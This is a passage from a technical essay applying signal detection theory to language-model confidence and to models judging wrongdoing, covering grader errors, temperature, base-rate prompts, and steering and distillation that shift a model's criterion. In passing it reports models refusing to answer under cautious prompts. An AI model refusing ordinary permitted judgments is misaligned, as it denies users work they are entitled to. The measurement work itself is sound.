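| Slope, 8 bins, regression, corrected labels | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| AUC, 20 bins | 0.773 | 0.713 | 0.836 |
| AUC, later analysis | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.839 |
| AUC, later analysis, corrected labels | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.847 |

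With 20 bins and regression, all the slopes are below 1. Cacioli concluded that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and that the variances were more unequal in the two instruction-tuned models than in human memory. But with eight bins, Llama-3-Base has a slope well above 1, and the slopes of both instruction-tuned models are close to the human value.

For the two Llama models, the fitting method seems to account for most of the change. Maximum likelihood on the original 20 bins gives slopes of 0.88 and 1.17, almost exactly the same as regression on eight bins. Cacioli attributes the gap between the regression and maximum-likelihood slopes to evidence that isn't normally distributed, particularly in the instruction-tuned models. But the gap is largest for the base model, at 0.39, while it is 0.25 for Llama-3-Instruct and zero for Mistral.

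Sparse bins are another possible cause. An average log-probability can't exceed 0 but can fall far below it, so equal-width bins may put many boundaries in a long tail of low scores. Nearly all answers, correct or not, score above those boundaries. The 20-bin analysis used the log-linear correction, and a regression would give the points from those boundaries the same weight as the rest. This would flatten the line, as with the lenient threshold at −2.5 in the running example. Eight equal bins hold 625 answers each, so none is sparse.

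Mistral's slope stays at 0.57 under both fitting methods and rises only when the bins change. Cacioli found a similar problem with Mistral's d_a, which moved by an average of 0.45 when he switched to equal-count bins, compared with 0.01 for Llama-3-Base and 0.06 for Llama-3-Instruct. He attributes the shift to nearly empty bins and considers the equal-count estimates more reliable for Mistral.

The AUCs changed too, which a difference in slope fitting can't explain. Mistral's rose from 0.713 to 0.855, while Llama-3-Base's barely changed. Wide bins lower the AUC by creating ties, but Cacioli reports that the AUCs in the original analysis were robust to the choice of bins. The descriptions of the grader also differ slightly, as only the original paper mentions removing opening phrases and detecting refusals. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed to these changes.

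The order of the slopes was more stable than their values. Mistral has the lowest slope and Llama-3-Base the highest in every row, and also on Natural Questions. On that dataset, the slopes for Llama-3-Instruct, Mistral and Llama-3-Base were 0.58, 0.54 and 0.84 with 20 bins and regression, 0.75, 0.68 and 1.38 with maximum likelihood, and 0.85, 0.64 and 1.24 with eight bins before the labels were corrected. This is reasonable evidence that the three models' curves differ in shape, but much weaker evidence about whether any one model's slope is above or below 1. In the eight-bin analysis of TriviaQA, the bootstrap intervals excluded 1 for all three models, but they reflect only sampling error, not the choice of bins or fitting method.

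### How corrected labels changed the ranking

An automatic grader may mark "The answer is Paris, the capital of France" wrong when the reference answer is "Paris". Cacioli had people check 1,200 of the original grades, and they found a missed-match rate (correct answers marked wrong) of 30.1%. He argued at the time that these errors lowered the estimates of sensitivity but didn't affect comparisons between conditions.

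The later paper shows that the grader did affect comparisons between models. Before the correction, ranking the four models by how informative their confidence was gave exactly the reverse of their ranking by accuracy, on both sets of questions. Mistral was the least accurate but had the highest AUC. When Cacioli changed the grader to accept longer answers that contained the right one, Mistral's AUC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, moving it from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to 0 on Natural Questions. Cacioli now considers the original pattern largely an artefact of a grader that penalized the most verbose model.

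The penalty could have raised Mistral's AUC if long answers also tended to have low average token probabilities. The grader and the score would then have agreed because both depended on length.

The corrected results aren't final either. A further check of 630 answers from seven models found that 18.4% of those the new grader rejected were correct, and this error rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. The ranking had already reversed once in an earlier version of the paper, when Cacioli replaced a measure based on meta-d′ that doesn't suit open-ended questions.

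Label errors have also changed results based on stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that exact matching had rejected "Hazell" where the expected answer was "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four percentage points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet. It also made both models appear much better calibrated, because a confident correct answer looks just like overconfidence when it is marked wrong.

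In a test on wrongdoing, the most likely label error may be a guilty file labelled innocent because nobody discovered the wrongdoing. If 10% of the files labelled innocent in the running example are guilty, the AUC falls from 0.826 to 0.79 and the regression slope rises from 0.80 to 0.96. If 20% are, the slope is 1.05. The mislabelled files add high scores to the innocent group, so its scores appear to vary as much as the guilty group's. Cacioli's slopes moved less and not all in one direction, probably because his grader's errors depended on the length of the answers and weren't random. A tester can check for this problem by having someone reread the highest-scoring files among those labelled innocent.

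### Slopes from different elicitation methods

No published study seems to have fitted zROC slopes for two or more elicitation methods on the same cases, about wrongdoing or anything else. Cacioli planned to compare the average log-probability with a score from the first token alone and had collected the data, but left the analysis for later.

The closest study is *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026). Seven models answered 524 TriviaQA questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, while the software recorded token probabilities for the same answers. Cacioli reports type-2 AUCs from 0.527 to 0.683 for the ratings, but no slopes and no matching AUCs for the token probabilities.

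Slopes for those ratings would have meant little, because nearly all the boundaries would have been among the few answers rated below 95. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a low rating in more than 500 answers.

A prompt can change the answers that a type-2 test relies on. In an extreme case from the same study, accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models when Cacioli replaced the numerical scale with ten verbal categories.

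To compare the methods directly, a tester would score the same labelled files with token log-odds, ratings and repeated runs. The tester would set the boundaries so that the same share of files falls between them under each method, fit each slope by maximum likelihood, and bootstrap whole matched pairs to get an interval for the difference between slopes. Scoring every file several times would show whether a noisier method's slope moves towards a less noisy one's as the noise averages out. The tester would have to leave out any model that writes only two or three different ratings, because its zROC would have only one or two points, and a straight line fits those perfectly however the evidence is distributed.

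## Threshold sweeps and real changes in caution

Moving a threshold over suspicion scores doesn't change how cautious the model is. A tester could instead warn the model that false accusations are harmful, ask for new yes-or-no verdicts, and plot the new hit rate against the new false-alarm rate. If the new point lies on the curve from the original scores, the curve also predicts how the model behaves when someone makes it more cautious. Otherwise, the warning has changed something besides the model's caution.

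### Why the points should fall on the curve

In signal detection theory, a warning changes the criterion but not the evidence. Raising the criterion in the running example from 0.75 to 1.5 turns model A into model B, and applying a threshold of 1.5 to model A's scores gives the same two rates as model B. Rating experiments rely on this equivalence. *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory* explicitly assumes that if people had placed their yes-or-no criterion between the ratings +2 and +3, the share of "yes" answers would have equalled the share of +3 ratings.

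Let L be a file's suspicion log-odds under the neutral prompt, and suppose the warning adds the same negative constant b to every file's log-odds. Under the warning, "yes" is more likely than "no" whenever L + b is above 0, which is the same as L being above −b. The warning therefore gives the same verdicts as raising the threshold on the original scores from 0 to −b.

The match fails if b differs between files in a way that changes their order. For example, a warning might make the model less suspicious of payments to relatives but more suspicious of software licences. The match also fails if the warning makes the model read the files less accurately. Suppose a strict prompt adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence in the running example. At model B's false-alarm rate of 6.7%, the hit rate would then be 35% instead of 50%.

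Ratings need one more assumption, which is that the boundaries between ratings are as steady as the criterion for a yes-or-no answer.

### Rating curves and real bias in people

The classic comparison is *Operating Characteristics Determined by Binary Decisions and by Ratings* (Egan, Schulman and Greenberg, 1959), in which listeners tried to detect a tone in noise. In one part they answered yes or no under instructions to be strict, moderate or lax. In the other they rated each trial on a four-category scale. The two methods gave very similar ROC curves.

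*Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* (2008) reports a more practical test. Nine radiologists read 155 mammogram examinations, decided whether to recall each woman for more tests, and rated the same examinations on a nearly continuous scale. On average, the recall decisions fell close to the curves drawn from their ratings. The test covers only the radiologists' usual level of caution, since nobody asked them to become stricter.

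*Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) collects ROC curves from laboratory experiments and several fields of practical diagnosis. Plotted on z-axes, the curves were fitted well by straight lines of varying slope, as one version of the theory with a movable criterion predicts.

Van Zandt (2000), in *ROC Curves and Confidence Judgments in Recognition Memory*, changed how readily people said that they had studied a word, and collected confidence ratings under each bias. The zROC slopes changed with the bias, whereas the rating curves would have coincided if only the criterion had moved. One possible explanation is that each confidence level has its own decision threshold, so the curve's shape partly reflects how people use the scale.

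The two kinds of curve could also differ if the boundaries between ratings vary. A meeting abstract from the Acoustical Society of America (ASA, 1995) reports that the criteria behind listeners' confidence ratings varied considerably, and that those for "no" responses seemed to vary more than those for "yes". In the running example, if the lenient boundary at 0 varies with a standard deviation of 1 while the strict one at 2.25 stays fixed, the hit rate at the lenient boundary falls from 0.885 to 0.826. A line through the two points then has a slope of 0.68 instead of 0.80, even though the evidence is the same.

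Another dispute is whether the evidence is graded at all. A judge might instead either find a decisive document or find nothing and guess. If the judge finds one in 60% of guilty files and never in innocent ones, and otherwise says "yes" with probability g, then the false-alarm rate is F = g and the hit rate is H = 0.6 + 0.4g. Changing the judge's caution changes only g, so the ROC points fall on a straight line. Ratings from the same judge could still trace a curve if the judge sometimes gives a file with a decisive document less than the top rating.

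Bröder and Schütz (2009), in *Recognition ROCs Are Curvilinear—or Are They?*, reanalysed memory experiments that had changed people's bias and collected only yes-or-no answers. Straight lines fitted the ROCs about as well as curves did. Dube and Rotello (2012) replied in *Binary ROCs in Perception and Recognition Memory Are Curved* that many of those experiments had only two bias conditions, and two points can't reveal a curve. Their own experiments with more conditions gave curved ROCs. Whether the ROC is curved may depend on the task. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* describes evidence that people use graded memory strength when they rank items, but all-or-none information in some tasks with confidence judgments.

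So the human results support the match as an approximation, but they don't guarantee it for a new kind of judge.

### Temperature is not a payoff

Cacioli tested whether changing the temperature could shift a model's criterion, as changing the payoffs does in experiments on people. He drew his curves by applying different thresholds to token scores at a fixed temperature. He compares them to what researchers on human confidence call "pseudo type-1" curves, because the criterion doesn't actually move. He preregistered the prediction that between temperatures of 0.1 and 1, the criterion would move steadily and the AUC would stay the same, within a margin of at most 0.016.

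The criterion moved, but so did the AUC. These are the results for TriviaQA at the lowest and highest temperatures he tried:

| Model | AUC at 0.1 | AUC at 2.0 | Criterion at 0.1 | Criterion at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral | 0.620 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.751 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Across both sets of questions, the AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146. Even in the range the prediction covered, the AUC on TriviaQA rose by 0.035 to 0.093. Meanwhile the answers got worse. Llama-3-Base answered 59.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6% at 2.0.

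Changing the payoffs in a listening experiment doesn't change the tone a person hears, but raising a language model's temperature changes the answers it writes, and Cacioli scored those answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, it almost always gives the right answer. At 2.0, it gives the wrong one a quarter of the time, and that answer's low probability makes it easy to identify as an error from its score. Many such errors would lower accuracy and raise the AUC together. Cacioli likewise attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of scores, not to better knowledge.

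The criterion's movement is also hard to interpret. Cacioli had described higher temperatures as more liberal, but the criterion became less liberal as the temperature rose. He fixed the boundaries between score bins at their values for a temperature of 1, so the criterion could appear to rise only because the answers' log-probabilities fell.

In a yes-or-no judgment of wrongdoing, the file and its label stay the same at every temperature, so the problem of changing answers doesn't arise. But temperature still doesn't control caution, because it divides the log-odds by a constant, which leaves a file at 0 unchanged. If we treat the evidence in the running example as log-odds, the model flags 88.5% of guilty files at a temperature of 0, 76% at 1 and 67% at 2, while it flags half of the innocent files at all three. Raising the temperature makes the verdicts more random but no stricter. If the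 model reasons first, temperature also changes the reasoning, which brings back Cacioli's problem.

In an exploratory test, Cacioli also used system prompts that told the models to answer cautiously or liberally, but these produced no graded shift. The cautious prompt lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25 and moved the criterion by 0.01 to 0.11, while temperature moved the criterion by 0.32 to 1.08 (see the table). The cautious prompt also made Llama-3-Instruct refuse 10.6% of the time and Mistral 8.0%. Here too, the instruction changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. A prompt about wrongdoing avoids this problem if it allows only "yes" and "no", but a model might still respond to a warning by refusing to judge.

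### Stating how common the signal is

Laubrock used a manipulation closer to the human experiments. He told six small base models and their post-trained versions that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each German text. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The score was the log-odds of "AI" against "human".

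The theory's benchmark for such a sentence is an ideal observer, who adds the prior log-odds to the evidence from each text. The prior log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 when the stated share is 80% and −1.39 when it is 20%, so raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise the score of every text by 2.77.

Suppose the average log-odds of 0.56 and −1.17 for the two versions of the contract with the director's sister came from a prompt that gave the share of wrongdoing as 50%. If the prompt gave 20% instead, an ideal observer would lower them to −0.83 and −2.56 and clear both versions. At 80%, the observer would raise them to 1.95 and 0.22 and flag both. The gap between the versions is 1.73 in all three cases, so their order can't change.

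Laubrock's models roughly followed this pattern. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it didn't move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The d′, which Laubrock computed from the AUC, changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. For the judge in the running example, a fall of 0.14 would lower the AUC from 0.826 to 0.80. The change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons, far more than chance would produce, so the stated share did sometimes affect discernment. In the 14 comparisons where the verdicts varied under every condition, the criterion always moved reliably, but d′ did so in only three.

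The size of the shift differed sharply between base and post-trained models. The table shows how far the average score moved between the 20% and 80% prompts, with the standard deviation of the shift across texts in brackets. The ideal observer's score would move by 2.77 (0).

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 (0.08) | 10.65 (1.54) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 (0.14) | 6.25 (2.01) |
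| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 (0.11) | 10.93 (2.34) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 (0.18) | 5.39 (0.89) |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 (0.24) | 1.21 (0.19) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 (0.27) | 3.67 (0.46) |

The base models shifted their scores too little, as people usually do, but by nearly the same amount for every text, which is close to a pure change of criterion. Five of the six post-trained models shifted their scores too far, and by different amounts for different texts. Laubrock speculates that they treat the sentence less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer.

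A shift of 10.93 centered on the concealed contract's score would raise the contract's probability of wrongdoing from 0.7% to 99.8%, whereas the ideal observer's estimate would rise from 30% to 88%. Writing "about one file in five shows wrongdoing" into a prompt could therefore suppress or provoke accusations far more than that rate justifies.

Two details weaken the contrast. Post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general, and the increase after post-training was smaller relative to the spread of their scores. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence named the human share first.

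Uneven shifts didn't necessarily worsen the ranking. For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, whose shifts were the most uneven, d′ changed by only 0.10 on average. The shifts may have been larger for texts that already had extreme scores, which would stretch the scale without reordering the texts. But the AUC can also stay similar when different texts rank highest, so a tester should compare the order of the texts under the two prompts directly.

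### Scores in reverse order

Some of Laubrock's models ranked the texts backwards. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments and Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on the chats, equivalent to AUCs of 0.24 and 0.28. Changing the criterion can't cause or correct a reversed ranking.

In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same verdict on more than 95% of the texts. Judged by the verdicts alone, this would have looked like only an extreme criterion. Only the graded scores showed that the model tended to rate the wrong texts as more suspicious.

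The texts did contain usable information, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats. Most of the post-trained models seemed to associate AI with long words, adjectives and a formal style, but in these chats the human messages had more long words and adjectives. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on the chats, though some models remained below chance.

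Training a model on labelled cases could improve its discrimination on one kind of text and reverse it on another. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the training data of OLMo 2. Its d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats, where the signs of AI authorship were different. A model tuned on concealed payments to relatives might rank cases of another kind of offence in the wrong order, so its AUC needs checking separately for each kind.

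Laubrock's pilot shows how much a change of prompt can do by itself. Four commercial models judged the chats under five versions of the prompt and rated their confidence:

| Model | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

No model attributed more than 16% of the AI messages to an AI with any prompt. Yet with its best prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the messages better than the people in a separate experiment, who had an AUC of 0.82. Moving the threshold on its ratings would have caught many of the AI messages that its verdicts missed.

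The ranges also complicate any test of caution. If the AUC can vary by 0.21 across five prompts, a change after adding a warning might come from the warning's wording rather than its meaning. A tester should first rephrase the neutral prompt several times and measure how much the AUC varies.

### Changing the criterion inside the model

Dong and colleagues changed the criterion without changing the prompt. Their test, FlipAct, asks whether using a tool is a wise choice in a physical situation, and a rule computes how strongly the facts favor acting. Each situation has a state v, with the goal at 0, and each tool changes the state by some amount t. The evidence score is

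ΔU = |v| − |v + t|,

or how much closer to the goal the tool brings the situation. "Yes" is right when the score is positive. A very dry room has v = −2, and a humidifier adds 2, so ΔU = 2 and the answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room, v = 3, the same humidifier gives 3 − 5 = −2, and the answer is no. An industrial dehumidifier, with t = −3, reverses both answers. These four questions form a matched set in which the tools and rooms stay the same and only their combination decides the answer, much as approval and disclosure decide it for the sister's contract.

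The evidence score here comes from the question, not from the model's output. Dong and colleagues fitted each model's rate of "yes" answers as a logistic curve,

P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ))).

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses one half, measures the criterion. With reasoning switched off, 18 of the 21 models with a well-determined τ were conservative. But the models mostly responded to whether the evidence was positive or negative, not to how large it was. In nine of them the rate of "yes" answers never reached one half, so τ was an extrapolation. The researchers therefore interpret only its sign and rank.

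A model can also appear cautious because it tends to answer "no". To separate this tendency from real caution, the researchers reversed some of the questions, as in "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant acting. If τ_d is the real threshold and b is the preference for "no", the measured threshold is τ_d + b with the usual wording and τ_d − b with the reversed wording, so half their sum is τ_d and half their difference is b. For 4 of 16 models, the preference for "no" explained nearly all the apparent caution, while the other 12 were still conservative after it was removed. A tester can run the same check by asking both "Does this file show wrongdoing?" and "Is this file innocent?".

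One way to move the criterion was *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it answers. The vector came from the difference between activations that led to "yes" and those that led to "no". On When2Call, the test of when to call a tool, steering made Mistral-Small-24B call a tool on 55% of examples, up from 37%, and moved its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13. The other four models moved less. These results give little evidence about whether steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because the researchers considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. In a wider set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed both checks against other vectors.

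The stronger evidence comes from *distillation*, in which the researchers trained a model to reproduce the answer probabilities of its own steered copy. They trained four models on half the questions and tested them on the other half:

| Model | τ before | τ after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
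| Gemma 3 12B | 2.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

None of the changes in slope was statistically significant. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, the data rule out a change larger than 0.12, but for the other two models they don't show whether sensitivity stayed the same. Training with a random vector moved τ at most a fifth as far.

The shift carried over to six other tests of planning or deciding when to act. The AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value for every model on the five tests where the researchers could compute it from the log-probabilities of the answers. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the match that signal detection theory predicts, because the models became more ready to act while their scores separated the two kinds of case about as well as before. The zROC slopes could still have changed.

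On yes-or-no questions, much of the change was a greater preference for "yes", and most of it reversed when the question was reversed. Models trained only to favor "yes" shifted at least as far on the four external tests with yes-or-no answers. Raising the log-odds of "yes" by a constant is equivalent to lowering the threshold on those log-odds by the same amount, which explains why the AUC would stay the same.

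On the two tests where the model had to choose or write an action instead of answering yes or no, distillation from the steered copy moved the criterion further than training the model to prefer "yes" did. This held in both models that the researchers compared. A curve drawn from yes-or-no suspicion scores may therefore be a poor guide to how a change in caution affects an agent that can write to a regulator.

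An investigator who has the log-odds doesn't need to make the model more cautious to get yes-or-no verdicts with fewer false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces them without the side effects of a new prompt. An investigator who receives only verdicts has to change the prompt, and should test the new one on labelled files. Its hit rate should match the original curve at the new false-alarm rate, to within sampling error.
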